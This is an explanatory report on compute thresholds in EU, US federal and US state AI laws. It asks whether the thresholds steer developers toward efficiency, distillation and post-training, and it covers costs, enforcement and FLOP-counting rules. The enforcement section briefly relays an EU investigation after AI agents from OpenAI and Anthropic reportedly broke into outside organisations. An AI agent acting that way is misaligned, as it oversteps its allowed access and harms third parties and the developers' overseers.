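# Whether compute-based AI rules shift research toward efficiency, distillation and post-training

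## What a training-compute threshold is and where the law uses one

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that legislators write into a law to determine which artificial intelligence models it covers. Developers who use more operations than that to train a model take on duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, most of which don't apply below the threshold. The European Union and California have thresholds in force. Thresholds in New York and Illinois will take effect in January 2027, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025.

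A model's capability depends on more than training compute. Developers can also train more efficiently, copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or let a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Each of these methods can produce a strong model while keeping the compute that the law counts low. A threshold might therefore push AI research toward them, leaving strong models outside the rules meant to cover them. But these methods also save money, so developers have reasons to pursue them regardless of the law, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate.

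### What the law counts

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A training run's total FLOP is the number of operations performed, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed because engineers rate chips in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled.

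*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that many AI data centres have used. It performs at most 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 of these chips running at peak speed would need about a year to reach. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips in practice achieve only part of their peak speed, a share that engineers call utilisation.

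Developers use these operations in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text or other data. Post-training is all the training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers rely heavily on RL to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

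A model also uses computation after training, each time it produces an answer. This is called inference-time compute. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason at greater length or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt.

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less training of its own. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves as researchers find better methods, so 10^26 FLOP can produce a more capable model today than it could a few years ago.

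### Why legislators chose training compute

A law aimed at the most dangerous AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are released. Some AI companies have suggested using compute. Pistillo and colleagues record that in May 2023 OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources like compute as a starting point for governing very advanced AI, and that Microsoft wrote the same month that a compute threshold might be the best option available.

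Heim and Koessler support training-compute thresholds partly because developers can estimate compute before training starts. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them closely and can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data. A regulator can then ask for precautions during the run itself, such as security against theft of the model. Test scores can't be used this way because they aren't available until the model has been trained. Outsiders can also check compute use. For example, a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used without looking at the customer's data or code.

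Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates assume a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic, and they exclude staff and any computation beyond pre-training. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model, so a high threshold also spares them. The California Legislature gives this reasoning in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), where it describes following the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It also acknowledges there that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. The protection for small firms also weakens over time because, according to Heim and Koessler, the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled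 about every 2.1 years. A fixed threshold will therefore gradually cover developers with less money.

The most contested part of the case is the link between compute and danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its "loss", or error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, which in turn tends to mean more harm if someone misuses the model and more people relying on it when it fails. Heim and Koessler do not claim that any of these steps always holds, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Models have become worse at some tasks as they grew, other abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, and the harm a capable model does depends a great deal on who has it and how well society can defend itself.

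Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter. It is easy to calculate early and would screen out the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The rest would undergo testing and risk assessment, and the safeguards required of the developer would depend on those results rather than on compute. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes a similar approach to online platforms. Platforms with 45 million or more monthly users must assess the systemic risks they create, although the number of users does not measure harm. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. They also think much of AI law should ignore compute altogether, because discrimination by hiring tools, breaches of copyright and liability for damage can all arise with small models.

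On this view, it is acceptable for some harmless models to fall above the threshold and some risky ones below it, as long as the filter catches most of what matters. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), writes that the line is hard to place because a broad definition burdens fairly benign models, while a narrow one lets dangerous models escape. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in both directions over time. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Reasons to raise it include falling compute prices and any evidence that the models above it pose little risk.

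### The thresholds so far

The first threshold to take effect was in the United States, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they secured it, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

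The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. That status alone brings lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

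California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and set a lower threshold for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost test. The compute total includes fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as writing and following a public safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

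New York's RAISE Act originally required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it also covered distilled models. Amendments of March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation provision with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. They also added California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's legislators had therefore seen distillation as a gap and written a rule for it, but they gave it up to share a common standard. A distilled model now falls under the New York law only if its own counted compute exceeds the threshold.

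Illinois followed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has California's counting clause word for word. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three state laws look intentionally coordinated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups them as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

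The table's dates and definition for New York come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

| Law | Training-compute line | Key dates | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Issued October 30, 2023 | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Pistillo and colleagues |
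| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Adopted June 13, 2024 | In force | Heim and Koessler |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Published July 2025 | In use | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never became law | Pistillo and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 2026 | California Legislature |
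| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; IRMI |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Signed July 6, 2026 | First duties January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits January 1, 2028 (engrossed bill) | Skadden; Illinois General Assembly |

The state thresholds may not last, because a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's prospects are uncertain.

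In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models had exceeded the American threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), were below it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that still only a handful have exceeded it, but gives projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Thresholds also differ between laws, so a model is "sub-threshold" only relative to a particular law. One trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would count as a systemic-risk model in the EU but fall below the threshold in all three American states.

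Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, wherever the company is based. To avoid these duties, a developer has to either withdraw its models from those states or keep its counted compute below the threshold.

### Direction or accounting

A training-compute threshold can redirect AI research, or it can change only how developers report their compute. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. To stay under SB 53's threshold, it moves researchers onto better data and more efficient methods, and ends up with an equally capable model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The law has redirected research in this case, because people worked on different problems and what they learned will shape later models, including other companies' models if the developer publishes it. Now suppose instead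 that the developer trains the model it had planned, but leaves some of the computation out of the total and reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The law has then changed only the reported figure. A tighter counting rule could correct that figure, but it could not undo redirection.

A third developer might train the smaller model because it is cheaper to run for customers. In each case, outsiders see a strong model whose training compute is below the threshold. They cannot tell from that figure alone whether the law influenced the developer's choice.

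Heim and Koessler would expect little deliberate avoidance. They list difficulty of circumvention among compute's advantages because, with a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute also cuts capability, so a model kept below the threshold is less dangerous. They accept that better algorithms weaken this link over time, but they class such improvements as natural progress. The argument is sound as long as methods stay fixed. However, developers decide every year how much effort to put into new methods, and a law that burdens the use of compute could lead them to put in more. The same research might then be natural progress for one developer and avoidance for another, depending on their reasons for doing it.

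How far a law could shift research depends on which computation it counts. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the federal order and the EU Act attach no duty to inference, and argues that capability increasingly comes from it. California and Illinois count reinforcement learning (RL) but also leave out inference. In those states, a developer that moves operations from pre-training to RL has the same counted total, but it can lower the total by training less and using more computation when the finished model runs.

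## When a threshold is worth avoiding

Developers pay for compute, so they have a reason to use less of it whether or not a law counts it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, used this to argue against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He compared compute with the size of a bank. Dodd-Frank, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. A bank may dislike the rules of the next tier, but it also wants to grow, so it seldom tries to shrink. AI developers, by contrast, already want to cut their spending on compute, so a threshold gives them, in Ball's words, "yet another incentive to find ways to use less compute".

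Most of Ball's evidence concerns the incentive developers already had to make models more efficient. He cites an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later, with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The only threshold in force when he wrote was the federal order's, which required little more than reporting. His examples show that the market rewards efficiency, but they can't show how much a law adds to that incentive.

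Ball narrowed the claim later that year. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he accepts thresholds as a way to get the largest companies to tell the government their plans, but expects them to fail when the rules they trigger impose real costs on developers. On this account, a threshold's effect depends on both the burden of the rules above it and what developers give up to stay below it.

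### The decision rule

A developer that looks only at money will stay below a threshold when

D > V + S

D is the cost of the duties that the developer escapes. It has five parts:

- paperwork, meaning staff time spent on notifications, documents and reports
- evaluation, meaning tests for dangerous abilities, including any by outside testers
- delay, meaning earnings lost while a finished model waits for release
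- liability, meaning exposure to lawsuits that the law makes possible
- expected fines, meaning the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of paying it

V is the value the developer loses over the model's life because the model is weaker than the one it would otherwise have trained. S is the net cost of the substitute method, which is what the developer spends on better data, distillation or new algorithms minus what it saves on compute.

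D should include only the costs that the threshold adds. A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP still has to do the documentation and copyright work that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists for every provider of a general-purpose model. A company that would test its models and publish the results anyway also saves little by staying below the threshold. A developer also shouldn't add the full cost of compliance to the full fine, since compliance makes the fine unlikely.

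S is negative when a new method saves more on compute than it costs to develop. If the model is also just as good, the developer will adopt the method without any law. The threshold changes the decision only when V + S is above zero and below D. If the sum is below zero, the developer would adopt the method anyway, and if it is above D, the developer accepts the duties.

The incentive is also concentrated near the threshold. A tax on compute would reward every operation saved, but a threshold rewards a saving only if it brings the total under the limit. A developer planning 10^27 FLOP would have to cut its run by more than 90% to avoid the American laws, while one planning 1.05 × 10^26 would have to cut about 5%.

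### What it costs to reach the line

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. At 40% utilisation it achieves about 396 trillion per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Both costs are twice Heim and Koessler's figures and cover only the final training run, not staff, data, failed runs or earlier, smaller experiments. At 30% utilisation, the costs would be a third higher.

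Two dollars an hour is now a low price. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers of computing time, and *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm's composite index, which combines short-term and contract prices, was $2.82 in November 2026 (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). A small firm without a long contract may pay more. IntuitionLabs found October list prices of $3.99 at the cloud companies Runpod and Lambda, and $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time at Amazon.

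| H100 price per hour | Basis | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Assumption | $14 million | $140 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $16.5 million | $165 million |
| $2.82 | Composite index, November 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $20 million | $198 million |
| $3.99 | Runpod and Lambda list price, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $28 million | $280 million |
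| $5.97 | Amazon prepaid block, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $42 million | $419 million |

The largest developers probably pay less per operation than any price in these rows, because they sign long contracts and use newer chips that compute more cheaply. Even so, the rise in rental prices strengthens the commercial reason to save compute without changing the legal reason.

For example, a developer might use better methods to cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 8 × 10^25 with no loss of capability, saving about $56 million in compute at $2 an hour. If the methods cost $40 million to develop, it will adopt them regardless of the law. If they cost $60 million, S is $4 million, and the developer will adopt them only if the law's duties would cost it more than that. If they cost $100 million, D would have to exceed $44 million.

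The example makes avoidance look more attractive by setting V at zero. A developer with better methods could also apply them to the full 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and get a stronger model than it had planned. If its competitors do that, a developer that stays below the threshold gives up the extra capability, and V may be far larger than anything it saves.

### Compliance costs for large and small firms

An estimate of compliance costs should count only what the law adds. The Future Society took this approach in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covered evaluations, technical documentation and quality management for models of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. It used the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 because that was the most "heavy-handed" version under negotiation. The estimates therefore assume stricter duties than many of the alternatives did, and they are based on a different text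 from the one legislators adopted.

As a rough estimate, ten specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, and about 2% of the compute bill for a single run of 10^26 FLOP. If D were no larger than this, such a company would rarely change how it trains its models to avoid it. The $3 million is also mostly a fixed cost. A company that already has one model above the threshold needs the team anyway, so keeping its next model below saves only the work specific to that model. To avoid the duties altogether, it would have to keep every model below the threshold.

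For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, the same team would cost 15% of revenue. Suppose the start-up plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold, at a compute cost of about $15 million. Shortening the run by a tenth would bring it below the threshold and save $1.5 million, and scaling laws predict only a slightly weaker model. Here D plausibly exceeds V + S. But the start-up would avoid the threshold by training a little less with its existing methods, which changes what it builds only slightly and gives nobody a reason to research anything new.

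### What crossing the line sets off

The EU's extra duties begin with notification, which is cheap and doesn't settle the model's status. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that a provider can use the notification to argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security cost more, and they continue for as long as the model is on the market.

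The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. A company with €10 billion in turnover risks up to €300 million, while one with €20 million risks up to €15 million, or three quarters of a year's turnover. The same maximum applies to general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, but crossing that threshold adds duties that a provider can breach. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, also lists refusing to give the Commission access to a model as grounds for a fine.

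California requires less, especially from developers with revenue of $500 million or less. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the report these developers publish with each new model must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A system card, the document that many companies already publish alongside a model, is enough if it contains these items. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

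Larger developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The committee calls this a "very light-touch approach" because the bill sets no standard that an assessment must meet. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and then do what it said it would.

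*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the penalty for large developers at up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a failure to comply, but employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for raising concerns. Even ten violations at the maximum would cost $10 million, about 7% of the compute bill for a training run at the threshold.

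A threshold is more worth avoiding if crossing it can delay a release. California requires developers to publish before or at release, but its listed duties don't include getting a regulator's approval. In the EU, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market since August 2, 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could do more damage than a one-off penalty.

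Revenue figures support his argument. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $25 billion in early 2026. A new model that raised that revenue by only 5% would bring in about $100 million more a month. Delaying the model by a month would then cost more than thirty times as much as the $3 million compliance team, and nearly as much as the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

But a weaker model also costs such a company money, and for longer than a delay does. If a model stays competitive for six months, a one-month delay costs the developer about a sixth of the extra revenue the model would have earned. Training a weaker model to avoid the delay leaves the developer better off only if that model earns more than about five sixths of that revenue. Delay is therefore a strong reason to stay below the threshold only if buyers would notice little difference between the two models.

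Lawyers disagree about how early the EU's powers apply. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. On Huijts's reading, a developer can finish a very large model and use it in its own research before most of the duties apply, so it has less reason to change how it trains to stay under the threshold.

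### How developers have responded

The EU's code of practice gives a public record of which companies accepted the duties. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, covers only those with systemic risk. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, which had refused to sign, was not on the list. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either.

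Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, citing its support for AI safety in a statement carried by The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. This is close to the opposite of what the avoidance hypothesis would predict. xAI accepted the chapter that matters above 10^25 FLOP and rejected the two that apply both above and below that threshold. It therefore publicly objected to duties it couldn't have escaped by using less compute.

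The signatures are still weak evidence of how the rules affect research. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, so refusing to sign removes no duties. Signing was also an easy way for companies already above the line to gain legal certainty. The list shows that most of the best-known Western developers chose to comply openly, but it can't show what a start-up just under the line decided, because a start-up that stays there has no systemic-risk duties to sign up to.

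In California, companies and trade groups could reduce D more cheaply by arguing for a weaker bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the committee's analysis, legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet the objections. A company that can help win changes like these has less need to reorganise its research.

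### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information within about a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. This set concerned transparency and copyright, so those companies would have received it however little compute they used.

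The office then turned to particular incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the office had asked both companies further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

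If the answers don't satisfy the AI Office, it can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can then restrict the model's access to the market and impose fines. So far, the only reported action has been to ask questions. For a developer estimating D, the questions take up lawyers' and engineers' time and are some evidence that the office follows up. The questions about incidents also went to companies whose models had caused trouble in public, and a developer whose smaller model did the same could hardly count on avoiding them. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

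### Light duties and the fear of heavier ones

One view is that the present duties are too light to change research, and the costs under the American laws support it. A developer that can pay $140 million or more for a training run won't redesign its methods to avoid a $1 million penalty or a report it may already publish. Smaller developers, which fall below the $500 million revenue test, are exempt from the heavier duties and so have much less reason to stay below the compute threshold. Illinois's yearly audit will add costs from 2028, but these would matter little compared with the value of a better model unless the audit delayed releases.

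The EU's threshold is more likely to be worth avoiding. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $14 million and $42 million at the prices above, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The systemic-risk duties have no revenue test, so a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. The maximum fine is never below €15 million, which is a greater threat to a small company. If any threshold has influenced developers, it has most likely influenced companies planning runs slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

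On the opposing view, developers respond to the duties they expect. Research can take years to pay off, so a company might invest in efficiency now because it fears stricter rules later. Some signs point towards stricter rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year would cost up to $91 million, compared with California's $1 million. Uuk also describes an open letter from three organisations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, that urges the EU to use its full range of powers, including removing models from the market.

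A company would have to discount these possibilities by how likely they are. A one-in-ten chance of duties costing $100 million adds $10 million to D. That could tip a decision where the new method almost pays for itself, as in the example where S was $4 million, but it couldn't justify a substitute that cost $44 million more than it saved. Fear of future duties is also a reason to stay under the threshold only if the company expects those duties to depend on compute and the threshold to stay where it is. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the state should change its definition of a frontier model. A company that spends years learning to build strong models just under 10^26 operations could find that legislators have lowered the number or replaced it. Fear of future regulation gives a company at least as much reason to make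 models safer or to lobby as to save compute.

So fear of crossing a threshold may strengthen a large developer's existing plan to use less compute, but it is unlikely to start one. Ball is right that thresholds and the market both encourage developers to use less compute, but at current prices the market incentive is much stronger. That would change if crossing a threshold regularly delayed releases by months. Avoidance is therefore most serious for legislators who want strong duties above a threshold, and largely not a problem for those who ask only for reports.

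The calculation assumes that a developer must actually use less compute to stay below the threshold. According to the letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding EU obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute use. A developer that can lower its declared total by choosing what to include gives up no capability and needs no new method, so V and S are both close to zero. Even light duties could then be worth avoiding if the developer thinks the chance of being caught is small.

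## How training compute is counted and how far it can be understated

Developers estimate a training run's total compute either from the model's design or from the chips they used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and allow any other that is accurate enough.

### Two methods of estimation

The architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

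training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a few parts of the network and leave the rest idle, so only the active parameters count.

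The formula ignores some smaller operations, including part of the work of relating each token to the others in a long text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checks how much this matters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

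The hardware method uses the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilisation

Estimating compute from the chips used, the training time and the utilisation works for any training technique, and an outsider can do it without knowing the model's design. Utilisation is the hardest figure to get, and Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation therefore gets estimates that span a threefold range.

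### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek (2024) published most of the inputs for both methods in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission does use total parameters in its version of the formula, but gives that version only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

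The hardware method starts from the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports using on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. If the H800 has the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time. A utilisation of 33% gives 3.3 × 10^24, the same as the architecture method. Assuming 40% instead gives 4.0 × 10^24, about a fifth more.

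The agreement at 33% shows that the reported figures are plausible but doesn't independently prove them, because 33% is the utilisation that makes the two results match. That value is well within the usual range, so the reported hours and tokens are consistent with each other. The hours also include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, while the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. Using only the pre-training hours raises the matching utilisation to about 35%.

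Number formats can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did part of its training in an 8-bit format, which chips typically process about twice as fast as a 16-bit one. An estimator who doubled the peak speed and assumed 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its worked examples, would get 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. That total would be three times as high for the same hours, because 50% is the wrong utilisation for that peak speed.

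### What the rules include

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its rule for ordinary general-purpose models is narrower and covers only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters.

Failed and experimental runs don't count toward training compute if they only teach the researchers something. DeepSeek likewise leaves earlier research and experiments out of its reported hours. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute on small experiments, find a more efficient method, and count only the final run. The developer would then have made a real change in its research without miscounting its compute.

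The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded material, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing a dataset it had generated.

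Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts too. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Renaming an updated version doesn't restart the count.

If a developer merges several models by combining their parameters, the Commission counts the compute that trained all of them. When a developer instead joins existing models into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute, although they had seen no evidence of it.

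Developers don't have to count the compute used for evaluations, training reward models (separate models that score attempts during RL), or training the teacher in distillation. They also leave out calculations that chips repeat only to save memory. A developer using the hardware method may need to subtract some of this work, because the chips perform it along with the work that counts.

The Commission doesn't mention the attempts a model generates during RL, though adjusting the parameters afterwards clearly counts. The general rule favours including the attempts, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble synthetic data, which counts even when the developer discards it. But without an explicit rule, a developer could argue that generating them is ordinary use of the model, because it doesn't itself change any parameters.

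In the EU count, an operation counts the same whatever number format it uses, so switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers can save a developer time and money but doesn't lower its total. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the architecture formula could fall to about 0.16 for experimental models that store each parameter in a single bit. However, they derive that figure from energy savings, so it isn't a count of operations.

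California's SB 53 has a much shorter counting rule. It covers only the original run, fine-tuning, RL and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). RL compute most naturally includes the model's attempts, but the definition doesn't name synthetic data, merged models or abandoned runs. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with integer arithmetic could dispute its total in the EU but not in California.

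### One run on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a start-up trains a mixture-of-experts model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data, which the start-up selected from 3 trillion tokens generated by a larger model with 150 billion active parameters. During RL, the new model generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts, and the start-up trains it on the best 2 trillion. The start-up also trains a separate copy on code and merges it into the main model.

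The table uses two operations per active parameter for each token a model generates, and six for each token it trains on.

| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.20 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning on 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.18 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| RL: adjusting the parameters | 0.72 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| RL: writing the attempts | 0.96 × 10^24 | Not named | Probably counted |
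| Generating private synthetic data | 0.90 × 10^24 | Counted, including discarded text | Not named |
| Training the merged copy on 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.54 × 10^24 | Counted | Probably a material modification |
| Abandoned pre-training run of 3 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10^24 | Not counted | Not named |
| Training a reward model | 0.20 × 10^24 | Not counted | Not named |

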